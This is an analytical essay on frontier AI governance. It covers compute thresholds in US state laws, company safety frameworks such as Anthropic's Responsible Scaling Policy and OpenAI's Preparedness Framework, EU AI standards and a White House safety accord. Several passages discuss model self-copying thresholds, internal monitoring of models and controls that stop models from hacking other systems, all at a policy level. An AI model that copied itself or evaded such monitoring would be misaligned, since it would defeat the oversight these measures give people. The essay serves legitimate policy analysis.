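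The department's instructions favour a definition very like the present one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, while capability tests do badly. The department must also make sure that the definitions reflect widely accepted national and international standards. Two more states have now copied California's number, so it will look more widely accepted than it did in 2025, although nobody has produced new evidence for it.

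Illinois will take longer. Its agency must report by January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed the act, and may recommend updates. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of six each year, a developer could by then use about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in July 2026.

The European Commission has the most direct power to change a threshold. The AI Act directs it to amend the threshold in light of technological developments, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that it can do so without a full vote of the European Parliament. The threshold was still 10^25 when the duties for these models took effect in August 2025.

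Congress could replace the state definitions all at once, much as the southern railways changed their gauge together. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the proposal, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), finds that OpenAI specified this override in far more detail than the threshold definitions or measurement methods.

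David's problem of timing also applies here, since waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out California's SB 53, calls this an evidence dilemma. The law is meant to ease it by making companies disclose more. But if the threshold is too high, the state will collect the least information about the models it wrongly excludes.

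### What could replace it

Anthropic proposed a lower threshold in June 2026, six months before Kaplan's post. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would close a gap in the state laws, under which a company funded by investors could train a huge model and avoid the heavier duties because it has little revenue.

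Some proposals set thresholds by revenue or spending instead of compute. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal from Anthropic, gives example thresholds of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the bill would cover models well below either of the current compute thresholds. Spending thresholds also count money spent on distillation, experiments and other work outside the final training run.

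Dollar limits go out of date too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that later rate, it spends $1 billion about every nine days. A limit that would have looked high for the whole company in 2023 is now small compared with its budget, and smaller rivals may soon cross it.

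Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. Heim and Koessler would use them to decide which safeguards a model needs once its training compute has passed a threshold. Tests can't easily replace that threshold, because there is nothing to test until training is under way. A law could set its threshold as a score on a combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built, which would at least reflect efficiency gains. But somebody would have to keep adding new benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

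Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, because a better method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model's loss also depends on which text it has to predict, so companies would have to agree on the text before they could share a limit.

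## Company safety frameworks and the laws that require them

Training compute determines which developers the new AI laws cover. Those laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic published the first such framework as a voluntary policy in September 2023, and by January 2026 large developers in California needed one by law.

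### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and modelled it loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), starting with ASL-1 for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the day, including Anthropic's own Claude 2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself without human help.

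Under the policy, Anthropic promised to have specific safeguards in place if a model had certain capabilities. ASL-3, for instance, called for security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. The company also promised to pause training or delay the release if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with biosafety. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, so people can study how to contain them, but the higher AI levels were for models nobody had built. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined, an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it", and promised to define the level before training an ASL-3 model.

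The idea came from outside Anthropic, which credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create a testbed for practices that could later inform regulation.

### How the form spread

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it welcomed the British government's support for such policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier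 AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Copying spared a company that had made a promise in Seoul from having to invent a method. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and to METR's list of common elements.

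All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. The framework from the Canadian company Cohere has no capability thresholds and deals with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Companies therefore had at least one workable alternative to Anthropic's design.

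### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The passage that METR quotes requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of threshold and lets each developer decide where to set them, how to test for them and which safeguards to use.

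New York's RAISE Act imposes the same basic duty to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), credits New York mainly with showing that a second state could adopt California's approach. Illinois then added independent checks of key disclosures.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is more specific. A company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers, based on what models can do, for each systemic risk it identifies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company still decides where each tier begins.

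The rule about an unreached tier is less demanding than Anthropic's similar promise to define ASL-4 in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped that promise in March 2025, a few months before the European Commission published the code. Anthropic had found that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Williams and Freund point out that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the voluntary policy without explaining why. The compliance framework it had published two months earlier covers all three.

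### Shared risks and different thresholds

METR found that most frameworks cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. These closely match the three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Companies agree less about other risks. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of OpenAI's 2025 rewrite, argues that the company downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

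Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. The table lists four for biological and chemical weapons. The Google DeepMind and Microsoft thresholds cover radiological and nuclear weapons too.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
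| OpenAI, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm at a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one |

None of these definitions puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". The labels can also mislead, because companies define them differently. A model that made it much easier for an unskilled person to build a known weapon would be Critical under Microsoft's framework but High under OpenAI's, which reserves Critical for models that help experts create a highly dangerous new threat or that can do all the technical work themselves.

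A model's reported risk also depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that from tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A company that used its rivals' latest models as the baseline could report little added risk from a very capable model. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out that comparison to avoid a race to the bottom. Its current policy lets the company argue that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If such an argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

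### Whether anyone tested the form first

This kind of framework spread before anyone had much experience with its higher levels. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after it published the policy and a year after the Seoul summit. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reached the High level for biological risk in July 2025. Anthropic had used ASL-3, its first demanding safety level, for about four months when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

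Even that experience was hard to interpret. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic said it had decided to protect its next model before determining whether the model needed that protection. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from biological weapons was low. But nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

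When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy, it said its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

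Karnofsky does credit the policy with one clear success. Anthropic made it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, mainly by adding classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes this would not have happened without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that a focus on protecting model weights drew attention away from routine security work. Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite, so he had reasons to find fault with the old version, but he is also one of the few insiders who have described its drawbacks.

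### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The first revision downgraded the self-copying test from a trigger for ASL-3 to a prompt for further checks. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic thus corrected an arbitrary early choice after 13 months. Magic, an AI coding company, still listed self-copying as a threat at the end of 2025.

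The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to settle.

| Version | Anthropic's threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | None |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: one for automating entry-level research, and one for dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
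| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress plausibly due to AI |

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the total gain at ninefold. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

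The most disputed change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that the new version dropped this commitment. It also turned some future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

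Anthropic's main reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. The old policy also gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of the promised protections may also have been unachievable. Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company had made its promise in 2023, when it was easy to keep because no model was near the higher levels.

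Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but came to think it better to be honest about a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They note that the promise had always included an exception for dangerous behaviour by competitors. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open.

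Google DeepMind has become stricter. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, since April 2026 the company has assessed some risks at an earlier stage and applied a higher security standard to misuse risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI faced its first serious case of a model that might reach its highest level, Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

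Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company's new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

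This is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does, although OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. The framework was less useful as a plan. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When such a capability emerged, the company had to develop much of its response within weeks and concluded it needed a broader approach.

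The EU code also requires a company that has signed it to have at least one tier that its model has not reached. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's framework, so after Astra, OpenAI would have to define a higher tier for cyberattacks.

### Room to learn, or an industry design

Anthropic argues that the law should make safety practices visible without prescribing technical details that may soon be outdated. The record so far supports this. Anthropic has revised its policy five times since SB 53 took effect, and Google DeepMind has also revised its framework, all without new legislation. If California had written the 2023 definition of ASL-3 into its statute, companies might still be applying the self-copying test that Anthropic had dropped.

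But a law that lets companies write their own rules can't hold them to much. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic predicted that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Eight weeks after it took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause. The law would not have stopped it either way, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and not in the document the law covers. A company can also limit that document to modest commitments.

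Critics argue that even a flexible law locks in the basic design, in which each developer writes a framework for its own models, sets its own thresholds and concentrates on catastrophes. Cohere's framework shows that a company could have started from more ordinary harms. Nobody seems to have compared the results of the two approaches before California required thresholds.

The design also has a flaw that Anthropic now acknowledges. Each framework covers only one developer, but the danger to society depends on all of them together. Five companies could each conclude that the risk their own models add is acceptable without anyone adding up the total. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. A law built around individual company frameworks does not provide for that, however often the companies revise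 them. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic's changes, still warn the industry against settling too early on one approach.

Anthropic is right about the details, since companies have repeatedly changed their thresholds and safeguards and the laws have not prevented this. But the critics are right about the basic design, because changing who writes the rules or which harms they cover would require new legislation.

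### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress turn the state laws into a national one. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states work out a common approach first and Congress then adopts it. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would eventually test the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

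At present, one state can improve on the common approach without waiting for the others. Illinois did so by adding independent checks to a design it had largely taken from California and New York, and OpenAI's proposal now includes annual audits. If Congress had overridden the states as soon as California acted, Illinois could not have tried independent checks. Lehane, however, urges states to keep to the same core provisions and warns that "policy creep" would leave companies facing a patchwork of laws.

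A federal law that overrode state laws would make some later revisions easier, because Congress could update the rules for the whole country with one act, whereas a common change now requires every state to amend its own law. But a state that found a fault could no longer correct it alone, which is now the easiest way to try out a different design. Anyone who wanted a change would have to persuade Congress, where frontier safety bills were still at the discussion stage that summer.

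Much would depend on how many details Congress left to CAISI. OpenAI wants institutions that can update standards as evidence improves. Khan (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that an agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will. It normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments and give reasons. OpenAI's plan leaves out this process, which slows revision but also makes it harder for the regulated companies to steer it in private.

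Khan also questions who would decide what counts as dangerous. CAISI would develop tests for hazards such as AI that speeds up its own development, but it would work with the leading companies and rely partly on their measurements. A neutral law could then depend on benchmarks that the industry had largely shaped. The annual audits would not solve this, because they would mainly check whether a company had followed its own framework. But Khan notes that Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests.

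Her most practical objection is that the country could lose state laws that already work before their replacement is ready. Congress can override those laws in a single sentence, but CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests and find enough qualified assessors. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until CAISI's tests were in use, which would also give the states more time to find out which parts of their laws need changing.

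## Safety standards now being written in Europe and the United States

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies to write standards for artificial intelligence. The first of these standards to help companies prove they comply with the EU's AI Act took effect in October 2026. Six American companies have given themselves much less time. On 3 December 2026 they agreed with the White House that each would have minimum standards for its own safety controls by 31 January 2027, 59 days later. Europe's process is formal and backed by law, while the American one is voluntary, but either could turn practices into fixed standards before anyone knows how well they work.

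### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. The rules require companies to manage risks, keep logs and protect their systems against attack, but leave much of the technical detail to standards. The Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC) to write those standards. The two bodies have had a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, since 2021.

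A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each harmonised standard for the AI Act after publication to check whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission lists it in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. Companies that follow the standard then gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply another way, but it then has to make its own case that its method is good enough.

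The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard mainly helps companies show that they meet Article 17 of the Act. A company could follow all of it and still have to prove separately that its hiring system is accurate and secure.

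Codes of practice carry less legal weight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, confirms in its recitals that these codes, including the one that developers of general-purpose models can sign, give no presumption of conformity.

The presumption gives companies a reason to follow a harmonised standard even when they know a better method. Suppose a company's own way of checking for errors catches twice as many as the standard's. The company could drop the standard's procedure and defend its own to the authorities, or pay to run both. Many companies would just use the standard. Unlike the record companies that moved to 78 rpm, AI companies will follow EN 18286 largely for the legal benefit.

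JTC 21 wrote a "home-grown" standard because the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, didn't fully match the Act, according to the newsletter writer adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. This was a choice on the merits, at least for complying with European law. It may also leave companies that sell in several markets with two management standards to follow.

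### Three years of drafting

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, but adamleonsmith reported that they had postponed this to 2026. In October 2025 their technical boards agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Under these measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments.

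Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties can respond. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first came out.

This saves time, but a fault reported during the enquiry can still go into the first version. By the time JTC 21 corrects it, companies may have trained their staff and built software around the faulty rule, which would give them a reason to oppose the correction even if they agreed with it. However, few standards have a replacement in preparation from the start, and starting early should make it easier to correct mistakes before they become expensive.

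EN 18286 seems not to have needed the shortcut. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, an online catalogue entry, lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the *Official Journal*. Even for a draft that was ready for its enquiry in late 2025, the remaining steps took about a year. A revised version would probably take about as long once it was drafted.

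Other drafts are further behind. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry in May 2026, about eight months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). The draft on logging, which sets out what a system should record about its own operation, followed three weeks later, more than 15 months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry that month.

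According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills that a professional AI ethicist should have, but EN 18286 was the first European AI standard to help companies prove that they comply with the Act.

### What the delay costs

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

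The European Union gave late standards as one reason for the change. Guidance was also late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would have forced companies to spend heavily on compliance without knowing exactly what the authorities expected.

The new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready. The Commission took 94 days to list EN 18286 after its adoption. The table is based on iTeh's expected publication dates for the cybersecurity and logging standards, and on the assumption that the Commission will take 94 days after publication to list them.

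| Standard | Publication | Listing in the *Official Journal* | Time left before 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | July 2026 | October 2026 | 13 months |
| Cybersecurity | January 2027 | April 2027 | 7 months |
| Logging | May 2027 | September 2027 | 3 months |

Three months is a short time for a company to change what its system records and test the change. The catalogue's dates are estimates, and EN 18286 came out slightly earlier than listed. But if the logging standard is delayed another three months, companies will have to comply without it or the EU will have to postpone the rules again.

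The delay also leaves the people these systems judge with less protection in the meantime. An AI system that an employer uses to reject job applicants was originally due to meet the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight from August 2026. Its provider now has until December 2027, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

The delay could also keep some older systems in use longer. According to the amendment, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could remain on sale in 2028 without the checks that a new competitor would need. If its maker significantly changed the design, even to make it fairer, the system would have to comply in full.

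This exemption spares companies from redesigning every existing product at once, but it rewards them for leaving old products alone. The 16-month delay lets more products qualify. Many AI products change so often that they may soon lose the exemption, but a hospital or bank that prefers a stable system might keep using an exempt one for years.

By David's reasoning about when to commit to a standard, the extra time is most valuable if people use it to learn. Companies can try out EN 18286 for more than a year before they have to comply, and JTC 21 could use their experience in the next version. But the EU postponed the rules mainly to let other people finish preparing. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard before anyone had run a high-risk system under the duties it supports, so nobody yet knows whether companies that follow it make safer products.

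In one case the EU decided not to fix a common format. The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for the plan each company uses to monitor its system after sale. The amendment replaces this with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can adapt the plan to their own organisation. Regulators may find the plans harder to compare, but a badly designed template will do less harm if companies can ignore it.

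### Who can follow the European work

Some of JTC 21's decisions are about values as well as engineering. IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that the standards bodies must make discretionary choices about how to design and use high-risk systems in ways that protect fundamental rights. For example, a hiring system might wrongly reject 10 per cent of good candidates from one group and 5 per cent from another. Measuring that gap does not determine how large a gap society should accept.

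It therefore matters who takes part. CEN-CENELEC described participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation, with members from large and small companies, universities and campaign groups. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check how much influence each group has. JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant list only with participants, and the Commission has defended this on grounds of data protection and copyright. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint about the process. Besides asking about access to documents, she asked the Commission whether it had the expertise to review the standards itself, and whether it would write its own "common specifications"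 to replace any that proved deficient.

On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the work of the standards bodies more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already listed EN 18286 by then, but more openness could still influence the next version of that standard and the standards that were unfinished.

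The general rules for European standards may change too, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the technology group OpenForum Europe.

### The White House accord

The American commitments began with a meeting between President Trump and technology executives on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a four-point accord on AI safety. They promised to adopt controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into other systems. The accord also calls for independent audits and for a board-level committee at each company to review reports on its controls.

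Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that technological change was one reason an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". If Congress had enacted the report's proposals, it might now be struggling to amend them. A voluntary accord avoids this problem, but companies can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

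The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

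Each company reportedly sets its own minimum standards, and there is no known common text. One company could meet the deadline by requiring two senior people to approve any change to the system that monitors its models, and another could meet it by leaving the decision to a single manager.

The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. An early start could be useful if the auditors help find weaknesses in a company's plans. But if they later check the company only against its own standards, they can't determine whether those standards are strict enough. The annual audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law have the same limitation.

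Common practice could still develop quickly without a common text. If a few firms audit all six companies, they will probably carry their methods from one client to the next. A government that later wanted a formal standard might find it easiest to write down what the auditors were already doing. The Gramophone Company may have settled on 78 rpm in a similar way, by averaging its catalogue. But all six companies could have overlooked the same danger, and averaging their practices would not reveal it.

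Six separate attempts to write minimum standards would be more useful if outsiders could compare them. A researcher might notice that only one company limited what its models could do on its internal network, and ask the others why they had not. Companies must announce a roadmap by the deadlines, but as reported, no one has to publish the standards themselves.

### The August testing framework

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. On 4 August the White House presented the framework to leading AI companies, which accepted it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 6 August that the administration did not plan to publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported the next day that many of the details remained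 confidential.

People familiar with the framework told reporters that a developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. They said officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs who has access, and the developer's employees may have only limited use of the model during that time. That limit could address a gap in many earlier proposals, which covered a model's public release but not a company's private use of it beforehand.

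The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the benchmarks behind that decision may be classified.

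A flexible definition can cover capable models that fall below the compute threshold in the state laws. But a developer can know in advance whether a state law applies to it. Under the August framework, it may have to ask an official, who may not be allowed to explain the answer.

Smaller companies and developers of open-source models worry that the framework will help the market leaders. Only a few companies attended the briefing, and the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. That would be a form of increasing returns, because each customer who insisted on a reviewed model would give developers another reason to seek a review that the law does not require.

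The exclusion could also help the smaller companies, because they would face fewer obstacles to catching up. Nolan reports both views, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger. The exclusion is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that concern officials in Washington. Their developers, however, would probably not have volunteered for an American review.

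Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that the process would be arbitrary and burdensome, and called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI.

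There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret. A company can't train its model on questions it has never seen, and a detailed test of hacking ability might teach people how to carry out an attack. Neither reason applies to the general definition of a covered model or to the steps of the review, so the government could publish those and keep the dangerous questions private.

### Whether tests can stand in for standards

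*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, a legal essay by Abdu and Jacobs (2026), gives a broader reason to be wary of rules built around tests. It argues that AI companies and governments talk about evaluations, including benchmarks and safety tests, as if they were standards, which gives evaluations authority they have not earned.

Abdu and Jacobs use "standards" to mean formal standards. Following the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they stress that experts develop these standards by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways to handle opposing views. These procedures give people who dislike a standard some reason to accept it.

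In most industries, people agree on a standard first and then test whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs think this order is reversed in AI. A company designs a test, reports a good score and presents the score as evidence of safety, although nobody outside the company agreed that the test was suitable or that the score was high enough. For instance, a developer that created a test of how its chatbot handles conversations with children would look like an authority on child safety even if no child psychologist had helped.

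This argument is stronger because many benchmarks are poor measures of what they are meant to test, and because companies can choose which ones they report. Abdu and Jacobs point out that this freedom makes tests a weak form of regulation. The more lasting effect may be that companies keep the authority to decide what counts as safe, however often they replace the tests.

Formal standards also have problems, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge. Large companies can pay for research, fill committee seats and support complicated requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Since about the 1980s, groups of private firms have also written standards faster by leaving out other interested parties. The six companies in the White House accord could do the same if they turned their separate rules into a common one. Europe's small drafting group is a milder case, because its drafts still go to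 a public enquiry.

One answer to Abdu and Jacobs is that people need some agreed practice before they can develop a better one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related point in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which they quote. He described the science of testing AI as "in its infancy" compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and called for money to improve measurement so that strict standards would mean something. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation and keeping technical experts from the industry in charge. In the passage they quote, Amodei asks for research funding and not for delay, although politicians could use his testimony to argue for delay.

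A committee could hardly have written a good standard for biological-weapons tests in 2023, because companies discovered the limits of the quick tests only by running them. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, but in a new field people may have to try several evaluations before they know what a standard should require.

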